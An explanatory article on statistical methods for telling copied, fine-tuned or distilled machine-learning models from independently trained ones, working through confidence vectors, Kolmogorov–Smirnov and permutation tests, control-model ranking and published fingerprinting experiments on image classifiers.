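# Using output confidence scores and statistical tests to tell derived or stolen models from independently trained ones

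## Confidence scores, suspect models and the question being tested

Companies that train machine-learning models sometimes suspect a competitor of running a copy, and the competitor seldom lets them inspect its files. Suppose a firm has trained a classifier that sorts photographs of wheat leaves into rust, blight and healthy, and a rival launches a paid service for the same task. The firm believes the rival obtained its model, trained it a little further on new photographs and put it online. The firm can run the same photographs through its own model and the rival's service and compare the scores. It has to judge from those scores whether one model came from the other or whether two teams with similar data independently arrived at similar classifiers.

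The reference model is the firm's own model, and the suspect model is the rival's. A derived model is made from the reference model. An independently trained model is built without the reference model's weights (the learned numbers inside it) or outputs, though its makers may have used much the same data.

Much larger companies have the same dispute. In September 2026, OpenAI accused its Chinese competitor Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Distillation means training one model to mimic the output of a larger, more capable one, as Deccan Chronicle explains in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Beijing made that accusation two months before OpenAI made its own. Some cases have ended more clearly. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for auditing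 language models, credits a comparison of distinctive model features with revealing that a Stanford student group had plagiarised a model named MiniCPM.

### From logits to a confidence vector

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

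p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose the reference model receives one leaf and produces logits of 2.0 for rust, 1.0 for blight and 0.1 for healthy. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. These three probabilities are the model's confidence vector for the leaf. The formula doesn't guarantee that 66% of leaves scored at 0.659 for rust actually have rust, but an examiner who only wants to compare two models doesn't need that guarantee.

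Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the vector unchanged, so the vector determines only the gaps between logits. For example, the gap between rust and blight is the natural logarithm of 0.659/0.242, which is 1.0. Dividing every logit by a constant, the temperature, changes the vector. At a temperature of 2, the same leaf scores 0.502, 0.304 and 0.194. The order stays the same but every score is different, even though the weights have not changed.

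Confidence scores are useful even though the predicted class is simpler, because good classifiers mostly agree on the class, whoever trained them. Two models that are each right on 99% of the same photographs must give the same answer on at least 98% of them. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model theft, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) distinguish accuracy, which is agreement with the truth, from fidelity, which is agreement with the target model, including its mistakes. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of derivation than shared correct answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, therefore proposed a test that queries the suspect only on inputs that the reference model gets wrong.

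Scores can be compared on every input, whether the models classify it correctly or not, because each model also divides the leftover probability (0.341 for this leaf) among the other classes. Similar divisions are a finer clue but not proof, because the usual training procedure pushes every classifier towards the true frequencies in its data. Two honest teams with plentiful data from the same fields could therefore end up with similar divisions too.

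A language model applies the same formula to a much longer list. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a vector h from the text so far. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) write the next step as ℓ = Wh, where W is a grid of learned weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits ℓ into a probability for every possible next token. In Olmo 3 8B, one of the models they tested, W has 100,352 rows, so each position yields a confidence vector with 100,352 entries, and a page of text yields hundreds of these vectors. Comparing two models' vectors is only meaningful if the examiner gives both models the same preceding text. If the models have different vocabularies, the entries in their vectors don't correspond.

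### How one model comes to derive from another

The rival in the leaf dispute could have obtained its model in several ways, most of which reuse the reference model's weights in some form.

| Route | What the copier does | What survives of the reference's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | Takes the files and serves them unchanged | All of them |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training the copied model on other data | The starting point, from which some or all weights then shift |
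| Pruning | Removes weights or whole structures to shrink the model | Those left in place |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights at lower precision, for example 8 bits instead of 32 | All of them, rounded |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | A blend |
| Extraction or distillation through queries | Collects the reference's outputs and trains another model on them | Normally none |

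Fine-tuning includes several ways of modifying a trained model. For language models, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for continued pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. *FIT-Print* (2025), a method for verifying ownership, includes experiments that retrain the last 10%, 50% or 100% of a model's layers. It also covers transfer learning, in which the copier replaces the last layer to adapt the model to a different task. A leaf classifier that now sorts insects still contains most of the firm's work, but its confidence vector lists different classes, so its scores can't be compared directly with the original's.

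The last row of the table includes "normally" because small models can be exceptions. Oliynyk and colleagues describe attacks that recovered the exact parameters of logistic regression, a very simple classifier, by solving equations built from its outputs, using one to four queries per parameter. Modern networks are usually far too large for this, and someone who copies one by distillation gets a model with new weights, trained to behave like the original.

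Researchers don't fully agree on whether such a student counts as derived. Shao and colleagues define a derived model as one that inherits a substantial portion of the source's learned parameters. Read strictly, this excludes a student with fresh weights, but their own benchmark includes distilled models among the derivatives. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) treats modification of an open model and unauthorised distillation as two forms of the same infringement. The wider definition, which includes distillation, seems more useful because an owner who objects to losing their work will not care whether the copier took the model's weights or its outputs.

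How a suspect model was derived does matter to the examiner, though. A fine-tuned copy starts with exactly the reference's behaviour and drifts away from it, while a distilled student starts with different behaviour and becomes more like the reference, mainly on the kind of questions the copier asked. Huang and colleagues observe that a student picks up its teacher's traits on the distillation data and similar inputs, and that these traits are typically weaker and less stable on unrelated tasks. They therefore assume that the owner can write queries close to the copier's target task.

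### What the examiner can see

An examiner with the suspect's weights and architecture has white-box access. One who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access, and that takes several forms. For the leaf above, a service might return any of the following:

- the full confidence vector: rust 0.659, blight 0.242, healthy 0.099
- the top-k scores, here with k = 2: rust 0.659, blight 0.242
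- the top-k labels in order, without scores: rust, blight
- a single label: rust

Top-k truncation at k = 2 hides nothing when there are only three classes, because the scores sum to 1 and the missing one must be 0.099, but it hides almost all the scores when there are 100,352 tokens.

Language models add a fifth, less informative level, at which the examiner sees only generated text. Each token is one random draw from a hidden confidence vector. Repeating the query lets the examiner estimate part of that vector. If a token has probability 0.66, its share of 1,000 draws will typically fall within about 0.015 of that figure. Estimating the probabilities of rare tokens takes far more draws. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for one of its query interfaces, lists a limit of 128 completions per request, so 1,000 draws at one position take eight requests.

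According to the same page, log probabilities of the output tokens are off by default, and support for parameters differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. OpenAI's archived recipe *Using logprobs* (2023) shows that users could then request at most five of the most likely tokens at each position. Finlayson and colleagues find that access to token probabilities has become increasingly rare, presumably because outsiders can use them to steal part of a model's weights.

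The operator of the suspect service decides how much the examiner sees. Operators may have honest reasons for limiting the output, but Godinot and colleagues list returning only the top labels as one way a thief might hide a stolen model. Operators can also change the outputs without changing the model. Shao and colleagues point to system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text), sampling settings such as temperature, and retrieval, which adds documents to the input. An exact copy behind a long system prompt can return scores very different from those of the reference model run without one.

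The owner can run the reference model as often as it likes. Huang and colleagues assume that the owner can also, when necessary, query other models with the same level of access it has to the suspect. Models known to be independent of the reference serve as control models.

### Null hypotheses and the two kinds of error

A statistical test measures how badly the observations fit a default assumption, called the null hypothesis. In the leaf dispute, the firm needs a derivation test, whose null hypothesis is that the rival trained its model independently. An identity test has the null hypothesis that the two models behave identically, so it doesn't test whether the rival derived its model from the firm's.

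Suppose the firm measures the similarity between its own confidence vectors and the rival's, does the same for 99 control models, and finds that the rival's model is more similar to the reference than any control. If the rival had trained its model independently, and the model were no different in kind from the controls, it would have had a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. That 0.01 is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The firm compares it with the significance level, usually written α, which is a threshold fixed in advance. If the firm chose 0.05, it rejects the null hypothesis and accuses the rival. With only 19 controls, this method cannot give a p-value below 0.05, no matter how similar the rival's model is to the reference.

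A false positive is an independently trained model that the examiner declares derived, and a false negative is a derived model that the examiner declares independent. The significance level is meant to cap the false-positive rate. Power is the share of derived models that the test detects, or one minus the false-negative rate. *DIPBox* (2026) deals with copied datasets, but its analysis also applies to models. In that analysis, power rises when copies and independent work are further apart on the chosen measure, when the measure is less noisy, and when the examiner uses more samples. Combining several measures can raise the overall false-positive rate. For example, an examiner who runs three unrelated tests at a 5% significance level each, and declares a model derived if any of them is positive, will wrongly accuse about 14% of independently trained models.

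*Witness Overlap* (2026) applies a black-box output test, which Nikolic and colleagues published in 2025, to 176 language models. The test detected 146 of the 160 pairs in which one model descended from the other, a power of 91.25%. It raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs, a rate of about 0.04%. That is a strong result, but one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were three times as high, 2,400 independent pairs would still produce at most one false alarm about a fifth of the time. The pairs are not independent either, since the counts fit 16 families of one root and ten descendants, with each descendant compared against the roots of the other 15 families.

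The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the suspect model was trained independently, and it takes no account of how common copying is. *VeriDIP* (2023), an earlier ownership test, is therefore wrong to describe it as the probability that the model is not a stolen copy. At the error rates from *Witness Overlap*, an owner who screened 100,000 models, ten of them derived, should expect to catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 42 independently trained models. More than four in five of the flagged models would be independently trained, even with a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

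The meaning of a p-value also depends on which source of chance the test accounts for. *Holmes* (2025), a method for verifying ownership of image models, draws a random sample of images, runs a paired t-test on the outputs and classifies the suspect as stolen if the p-value falls below α. The test is meant to guard against a lucky or unlucky choice of images. If the suspect's average result is even slightly past the method's threshold, using more images will lower the p-value, and the same might be true of an independent model trained on similar data. The 99 controls in the leaf example instead account for variation between independent models, which would presumably matter more to a court.

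With watermarking, the owner plants a secret signal in the model or its outputs before release and later checks the suspect model for it. Comparing confidence scores needs no such preparation, so it works on models that have already been released. Comparing weights requires the suspect model's files, which the owner does not have if the model can only be queried through a service.

Weights can be direct evidence, but *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found clear drops in similarity for two weight-based measures on some fine-tuned models. Watermarks give a better guarantee against false accusation. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), the owner draws a secret key at random, and the bound on false positives holds for any fixed set of suspect outputs, because an innocent model's outputs cannot depend on a key its makers never encountered.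 Owners can also test this guarantee. *Watermark Basins* (2026), on detecting distilled language models, reports a trial of 100 keys on 65 combinations of innocent model and sampling temperature, in which the share of false accusations matched the chosen threshold. Comparisons of unmarked models involve no random key, and Godinot and colleagues state that such methods have no theoretical guarantee on the false-alarm rate. The examiner therefore has to estimate that rate from control models, and the quality of the estimate depends on how many there are and how closely they resemble what an honest rival would have built.

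## What the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and its alternatives can prove in theory

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test checks whether two lists of numbers come from the same distribution. It needs no control models because its ready-made threshold works for any continuous distribution. Two 2018 papers applied it to confidence scores. *Déjà Vu* (Sablayrolles, Douze et al.) used it to detect whether someone had trained an image classifier on its validation images, and *KS(conf)* used it to detect when a deployed classifier is working outside the conditions it was built for. Both compared one model's scores on two sets of images. An examiner who suspects copying usually compares two models on one set of images, which breaks one of the test's assumptions.

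### The test on ten leaves

Suppose the examiner in the leaf dispute runs ten photographs through both models and records the top-class confidence, the largest entry in each confidence vector.

| Leaf | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Suspect | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

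The examiner first sorts each row:

- reference: 0.45, 0.58, 0.66, 0.76, 0.83, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99
- suspect: 0.41, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.74, 0.79, 0.81, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98

Next comes a cumulative curve for each model. Its height at a score x is the share of that model's scores at or below x, so each curve starts at 0, climbs by a tenth at each of its ten scores and ends at 1. If F_R is the reference's curve and F_S the suspect's, the KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

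D = max over x of |F_S(x) − F_R(x)|.

At a score of 0.70, the suspect's curve has risen four steps and the reference's three. The suspect's curve then rises three more steps, at 0.74, 0.79 and 0.81, while the reference's rises one, at 0.76. At 0.81 the heights are therefore 0.7 and 0.4. No gap is larger, so D = 0.3.

For n scores from one model and m from the other, the large-sample threshold at the 5% level is

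1.358 × √((n + m)/(nm)).

Sablayrolles and colleagues give the general version, in which the multiplier is √(−½ ln(α/2)) for a significance level α. With ten scores per model, the threshold is 0.61, about twice the observed gap. The formula is only approximate for samples this small, but an exact calculation also gives no rejection. The p-value is 0.79, and D would have to reach 0.7 to reject.

The threshold shrinks as the examiner collects more scores. Suppose the rival has lightly fine-tuned the firm's model, and the gap between the two curves is 0.05 no matter how many photographs the examiner uses.

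| Inputs per model | 5% threshold for D | Result when D = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | Not rejected |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | Not rejected |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | Rejected |

The test classifies the same copy as "the same" as the reference with 1,000 photographs and as different with 10,000. The result changes at about 1,475 photographs.

### Identity tests and derivation tests

The copy gets two different results because KS is an identity test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) formally states the null hypothesis of such tests as the claim that, for every prompt, the model behind a service has the same response distribution as the reference model. The alternative is that the distributions differ on at least one prompt.

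The null hypothesis that two models are identical is the right one for checking that a service is running the model it advertises. A customer who pays for a particular model has a complaint if the provider serves a quantised version, a fine-tuned version or another model altogether, so the test doesn't need to distinguish between these cases. But a model owner looking for copies does need to distinguish them, because the quantised and fine-tuned versions are derived models and the third may be independent. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore doesn't show that the suspect model is independent. Even a slightly fine-tuned copy could produce a rejection if the examiner uses enough inputs.

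Failing to reject doesn't show copying either. An honest rival whose classifier is about as confident as the firm's could also have D = 0.05, and would then get the same results in the table as the copy. With few inputs, a failure to reject is very weak evidence about any suspect. With ten leaves, the test could not have rejected for any gap up to 0.6.

Identity tests can also detect changes over time. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) applies KS to features of generated text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, to detect when a provider has changed a language model. However, it describes the result as the probability that the null hypothesis holds, the same kind of mistake as in *VeriDIP*.

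KS is weak even as an identity test, because sorting the scores discards which leaf each one belongs to. A third model could return the reference's ten scores in the opposite order of confidence, giving 0.45 to the leaf the reference scores at 0.99, 0.58 to the leaf the reference scores at 0.97, and so on. The sorted lists would be identical, so D = 0, even though the two models' scores would differ by an average of 0.28 per leaf. Any other reshuffling of the scores across leaves would also give D = 0.

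### Scores from shared inputs

The KS threshold assumes that the two samples are independent. In the leaf comparison they are not, because each photograph contributes a score to both. A blurred photograph, for example, is likely to lower both scores. *A detection analysis for temporal memory patterns at different time-scales* (2023) lists this kind of dependence among the violations of the test's assumptions. When the scores move together, so do the two cumulative curves, and D tends to be smaller than it would be for independent samples. The standard threshold is then too high, so the test rejects too rarely.

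Giving each model its own random set of photographs makes the samples independent and the threshold valid again, but the examiner can no longer compare the models on the same leaf.

An ordinary permutation test still assumes independent samples, because it breaks up the pairs of scores. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) describes the usual procedure for KS: pool all the scores, randomly split them into two groups of the original sizes, recompute D, repeat many times, and see where the real D ranks. This only removes the need for a large-sample formula.

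The examiner should instead swap scores only within each leaf:

1. Choose a statistic and compute it on the real data. It can be D, the average difference or anything else fixed in advance.
2. Toss a coin for each leaf. On heads, exchange the reference's score and the suspect's score for that leaf.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat from step 2 many times.
4. The p-value is the share of arrangements, counting the real one, with a statistic at least as large as the real one.

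If the two models behave alike, the two scores for each leaf can be swapped between them, and every resulting arrangement is equally likely. Ten leaves allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, few enough to list in full. The suspect's scores are lower than the reference's by 0.056 on average, and 70 of the 1,024 arrangements produce an average difference at least that large in either direction, so the p-value is 70/1,024, or 0.068. Pooling the scores and ignoring the pairs would give a p-value of about 0.5 for the same statistic, because most of the variation in the table is between easy and hard leaves. Swapping within leaves removes that variation from the comparison.

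With 1,000 inputs there are too many arrangements to list, so the examiner draws perhaps 999 at random. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that a test based on random draws is still exact at suitable significance levels if the original arrangement is counted as one of them.

Economists have the same problem when they measure the same firms or markets repeatedly. In *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data*, Bugni, Bunting and Ren (2024) simulated pairs of measurements with a correlation of 0.5 and tested at the 5% level whether the two had the same distribution. When the distributions were the same, the test that shuffled all the measurements together rejected only about 1% of the time. When one measurement had 1.5 times the variance of the other, that test detected the difference in 29% of simulations with 480 pairs, while swapping within pairs detected it in 65%.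 They also proved that swapping within pairs is accurate in large samples if the two distributions match, and valid in samples of any size if the two measurements in a pair are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

In their results, the simplest version of the shuffle wrongly rejected the null hypothesis about 13% of the time instead of 5% when each unit had three unequally correlated measurements. This is a realistic case when testing a reference, a suspect and a control model together, because a derived model will usually correlate more strongly with the reference than a control does. Adjusting the statistic for the estimated variances and correlations brought the error rate back to about 5%.

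*Differentially Private Kolmogorov-Smirnov-Type Tests* (2022) includes a paired form of the KS test. The examiner subtracts one model's score from the other's on each input and compares the distribution of the differences with its mirror image around zero. If neither model tends to score higher, the two distributions should match. In the leaf data, eight differences are positive and two are negative, so the cumulative curves are 0.6 apart at zero, twice the gap in the unpaired test.

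These repairs make the p-value correct, but the null hypothesis is still that the models behave alike. A more sensitive identity test will reject that hypothesis sooner for a lightly fine-tuned copy.

### Measures that detect what KS misses

The KS test uses only the largest gap between the two curves. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps over the whole range, so it can detect a gap that is small everywhere but extends across most of the range.

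Zhu and colleagues built their audit on a version of it that keeps each comparison within one prompt. For each prompt they take one response from the service and many from the reference model, and give every response a score based on how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. They then record the share of reference responses that score lower than the service's response, breaking ties at random. If the two models are identical, these shares, or ranks, should spread evenly between 0 and 1. For n ranks sorted from smallest to largest, r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, the statistic is

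ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

Four evenly spread ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the statistic its minimum value, 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, because all of the service's responses score higher than most of the reference's responses. In the paper's experiments, this test detected substituted models more reliably than a KS baseline did.

Both KS and Cramér–von Mises need a single number per input, but a confidence vector has several, and two models can match on the largest while disagreeing about the rest. For example, the leaf vector from earlier has 0.659 for rust, 0.242 for blight and 0.099 for healthy, and a suspect model could return 0.659, 0.099 and 0.242 for the same leaf. If the models differ this way on every leaf, D for the top-class confidences is zero, even though the models always disagree about the most likely alternative to rust.

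The examiner could run a separate KS test for each class, but each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. Dima and colleagues account for this in their own tests with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Starting from a level of 0.05, three classes would need a level of 0.017 each. A language model with 100,352 tokens would need a level of about 0.0000005 for each token, which would make small differences very hard to detect.

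Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors in a single test. The examiner picks a function k, known as a kernel, that scores how similar two vectors are, and computes

MMD² = average k(reference, reference) + average k(suspect, suspect) − 2 × average k(reference, suspect).

MMD is close to zero if both sets of vectors come from the same distribution, because a vector from one model is then as similar to the other model's vectors as to its own model's. With a suitable kernel and enough data, any difference between the distributions makes it positive. The kernel can also compare pieces of text, so the test works on services that return no scores. However, this basic form of MMD has the same limitation as KS, because shuffling one model's vectors across inputs doesn't change the result.

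Paired measures depend on which score belongs to which input. The simplest is the mean absolute difference, which is 0.076 for the suspect in the ten-leaf table and 0.28 for the model with reversed scores. For whole vectors, the equivalent is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0.143 for the two vectors that swap blight and healthy.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each vector with their average. For vectors p and q with average a = (p + q)/2, it is

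JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/aᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/aᵢ).

It runs from 0 for identical vectors to 1 for vectors with no overlap, and is 0.045 for the same two vectors. It gives more weight than total variation to disagreements about unlikely classes. For example, raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.011 adds far more to it than raising one from 0.500 to 0.510, while total variation counts the two changes equally. This may help when the evidence of copying is in the small probabilities assigned to unlikely classes.

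Correlation measures whether the two models' scores rise and fall together across inputs. It is 0.88 for the suspect in the table and −0.85 for the reversed model, which the KS test could not distinguish from the reference. Correlation doesn't change if you add a constant to every score or multiply every score by the same positive factor, so it should work better than the mean absolute difference when a rival has uniformly lowered the service's scores.

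Mutual information is more general still. It measures how much one model's output reduces uncertainty about the other's:

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where p(x, y) is the share of inputs on which the reference gives output x and the suspect gives output y, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares for each output alone. Suppose the rival has relabelled the classes, so that the service always answers "blight" where the firm's model answers "rust", "healthy" for "blight" and "rust" for "healthy". The two models never agree. If the three labels are equally common, though, their mutual information is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the highest possible value. In principle the measure even works for two models with different lists of classes, such as leaves and insects, so long as both receive the same photographs. The drawback is that estimates from few inputs tend to come out too high, particularly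 when there are many possible outputs.

### Why unrelated models agree

A paired test of the null hypothesis that two models' scores are uncorrelated would not reliably distinguish copies from independently trained models. It would reject the null for copies, but also for almost every competent independent model, because most models give high scores to the same inputs. Any decent classifier will give a high score to a sharp photograph of an obviously rusty leaf and a low score to a blurred one taken in poor light.

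Suppose each model's score is the sum of two parts with equal variance, one for the difficulty of the leaf and one for the model's own quirks. The scores of two independently trained models would then have a correlation of 0.5. With 1,000 leaves, the p-value for that correlation under the null hypothesis of no correlation is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The test would wrongly flag every competitor as a copy, and more leaves would make the p-value even smaller. Zero mutual information is also unsuitable as a null hypothesis, because both models' scores depend on leaf difficulty even when the models are trained independently.

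"No correlation" can be a sound null hypothesis if one of the two quantities is random by design. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of a language model's training data as that quantity. A model tends to retain text it saw late in training slightly better than text it saw early, so the test correlates the probability that the suspect assigns to each of the owner's training examples with the example's position in the owner's training run. If the owner shuffled the data, an example's position is unrelated to its difficulty. An independent model's scores then have no systematic correlation with the order, even if it was trained on the same texts, and the p-value is exact.

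Some texts are harder to predict than others, and this variation still adds noise to the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on a model from Pythia, a family of open research models, using 20 million tokens of its own training data. The p-value was 0.21, so the test could not link the model even to its own training run. When they subtracted the scores of a separately trained Pythia model of the same size to correct for each text's predictability, the p-value fell to 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Subtracting the scores of Llama 3 8B, a model from a different family, lowered it only to 0.008. A comparison model seems most useful when it closely resembles the one under test.

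Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, get exact p-values from a different source of randomness, the random weights each model has before training. Their null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes, so they can generate many equally likely versions of one model and check whether the real one matches the other model unusually well. But the test needs both models' weights, and it treats a model distilled from another's outputs as independent, so it can't detect copying through queries.

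Both methods rely on a random choice in the owner's training run. The examiner of the leaf classifiers has no usable record of such a choice, so the remaining option is to use control models.

### Ranking the suspect among control models

The earlier example with 99 controls is one case of a general formula. Let s₀ be the similarity between the reference and the suspect on some measure, and let s₁ to s_m be the similarities between the reference and m control models on the same inputs. Under the null hypothesis, and without ties, the suspect is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top k is k/(m + 1). If b controls are at least as similar to the reference as the suspect is, the suspect ranks in place b + 1, and the p-value is

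p = (1 + b)/(m + 1).

A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 controls, all less similar to the reference than the suspect is. If one control is at least as similar to the reference as the suspect is, the examiner needs at least 39 controls in total. Ties count in the suspect's favour, so they can only make the test more conservative.

The p-value should be (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of controls and b is the number at least as similar as the suspect. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why leaving out the ones and using b/m is wrong. With 20 controls, b/m is at or below 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. An innocent suspect has a 2 in 21 chance of this, so the false-positive rate is 9.5% rather than the intended 5%. When b is 0, which happens to one innocent suspect in 21, b/m gives a p-value of zero. The mistake gets more serious as the number of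 tests grows. In the paper's genetics example, with 30,000 genes and 1,000 random permutations for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them had any real effect. An owner who screened 30,000 suspects against 1,000 controls would have the same problem.

The examiner can use any measure of similarity, as long as they choose it before seeing the results. They could even use D, counting a smaller D as more similar and ignoring the usual KS threshold, but it would probably be a poor choice. Suppose the lightly fine-tuned copy has D = 0.05, and six of the 19 controls have a D at least that small because they are about as confident overall as the reference. The p-value is then 7/20, or 0.35. If the copy has the smallest mean absolute difference of all 20 models, using that measure instead gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, on the same data.

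Extra inputs make each similarity more precise, but they can't lower the p-value below 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of control models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reached this limit in *Radioactive Feedback*, which studies a provider who hides a pattern of preferences in the grades it gives to another company's model during training. In each of two settings, they compared eight models trained on such grades with 100 control models. All eight showed the pattern more strongly than every control, so each had a p-value of 1/101, just under their 1% significance level. The weakest of the eight beat the highest control by more than five percentage points, but the p-value depends only on rank, so a much narrower win would have given the same value.

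Controls can also be compared with the suspect instead of the reference. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the suspect agrees with the reference more than with any control. This protects an independently trained suspect that agrees closely with every good model, because it will also agree closely with the controls. The protection is weaker if the reference is unusually typical, because independent models may then agree with it more than with any control. An examiner with enough controls could make both comparisons and require the similarity between suspect and reference to rank unusually high in each.

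The formula (1 + b)/(m + 1) depends on one assumption, that an innocent suspect is exchangeable with the controls. This means that only chance should make it more or less similar to the reference than they are. The models can still be related to one another. For example, the controls may all have learned from the same public photographs, provided the suspect did too.

This could easily fail in the leaf dispute. Suppose the firm and the rival both photographed wheat in the same region, while the makers of the 19 controls used pictures from elsewhere. An honest rival might then rank first 30% of the time. The formula would still give a p-value of 0.05, but the true false-positive rate would be 30%. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) and Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that independent models trained on similar data can look related. Li and colleagues made their own suspect models,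 so they could train their controls by nearly the same recipe, but the firm has to guess how an honest rival would have trained its model.

Even with ideal controls, a low p-value shows only that the two models are more alike than chance would explain. Most of these similarity measures are symmetric, so the firm's model could equally have come from the rival's, and the examiner would need dates or training records to tell which was derived from the other. The two models might also share an ancestor. If both companies fine-tuned the same public image model, their classifiers may be more alike than any two trained from scratch, even though neither company copied the other. In that case, the control models must also be fine-tuned from that public model.

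## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

Researchers who make both the copies and the independently trained models know which suspect models are copies, so they can count a test's errors directly. Image classifiers suit these experiments because they are small enough that researchers can train dozens of them.

No published experiment appears to have used a KS test on confidence scores to separate fine-tuned classifiers from independently trained ones, so the test's error rates here are unknown, with either full or partial confidence vectors. Sablayrolles and colleagues and *KS(conf)* used KS tests for other purposes.

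Published methods for detecting copies mostly use paired distances, though some use labels alone. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), for example, the owner declares a suspect model pirated if it returns the expected label on a large enough share of specially altered images. Most of the methods below also use altered images. Each image tests something different, so a KS test would lose much of the information they were made to provide, because it ignores which score belongs to which image.

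### Early comparisons of output patterns

Two papers from 2021 and 2022 introduced the idea of comparing output patterns. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but later experiments use much the same design.

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *ModelDiff* (2021), started from ordinary images and altered each one slightly so that the reference model's output changed as much as possible. Such an altered image is called an adversarial example. They then measured how far each model's output moved between the ordinary image and the altered one, and listed these movements in a vector. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

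cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ²).

In the paper's illustration, three image pairs change the first model's output by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the second model's by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the third model's by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The cosine similarity between the first two models' sets of changes is 0.998, while between the first and third it is 0.635. The method never compares one model's classes with another's, so it would still work if the rival had turned the firm's leaf classifier into an insect classifier.

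Li and colleagues tested ModelDiff on 144 pairs of models in which one was derived from the other. For each pair, they made 71 comparison pairs by replacing one of the two models with an unrelated one, and counted a success only if the real pair was more similar than all 71. ModelDiff succeeded on 132 pairs, or 91.7%. It failed on all 12 models that had learned from the reference model's outputs and had a different architecture. When the test used only ordinary images, without the altered ones, the success rate on the 84 simplest pairs fell to 61% of its usual value.

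Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Copy, Right?* (2022), compared the confidence vectors themselves. Their system, DeepJudge, averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' vectors over a set of adversarial examples. They trained each reference model on half of a dataset. They trained independent models with the same architecture, some on the same half with different random starting weights and others on the other half. The table gives the average divergence for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

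| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 0.162 | 0.043 |
| Last layer reset, then all layers retrained | 0.197 | 0.251 |
| 20% of weights pruned, then fine-tuned | 0.128 | 0.064 |
| 60% of weights pruned, then fine-tuned | 0.233 | 0.091 |
| Independent, same data as the reference | 0.603 | 0.395 |
| Independent, other half of the data | 0.615 | 0.429 |
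| Threshold for declaring a copy | 0.537 | 0.356 |

Training an independent model on all the same data as the reference model made it only slightly more similar to the reference, and still far less similar than a copy. This suggests that an honest rival with similar training data is unlikely to be mistaken for a copier. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen derived model looks more similar to the reference than a randomly chosen independent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 1.00 across 30 copies and 24 independent models.

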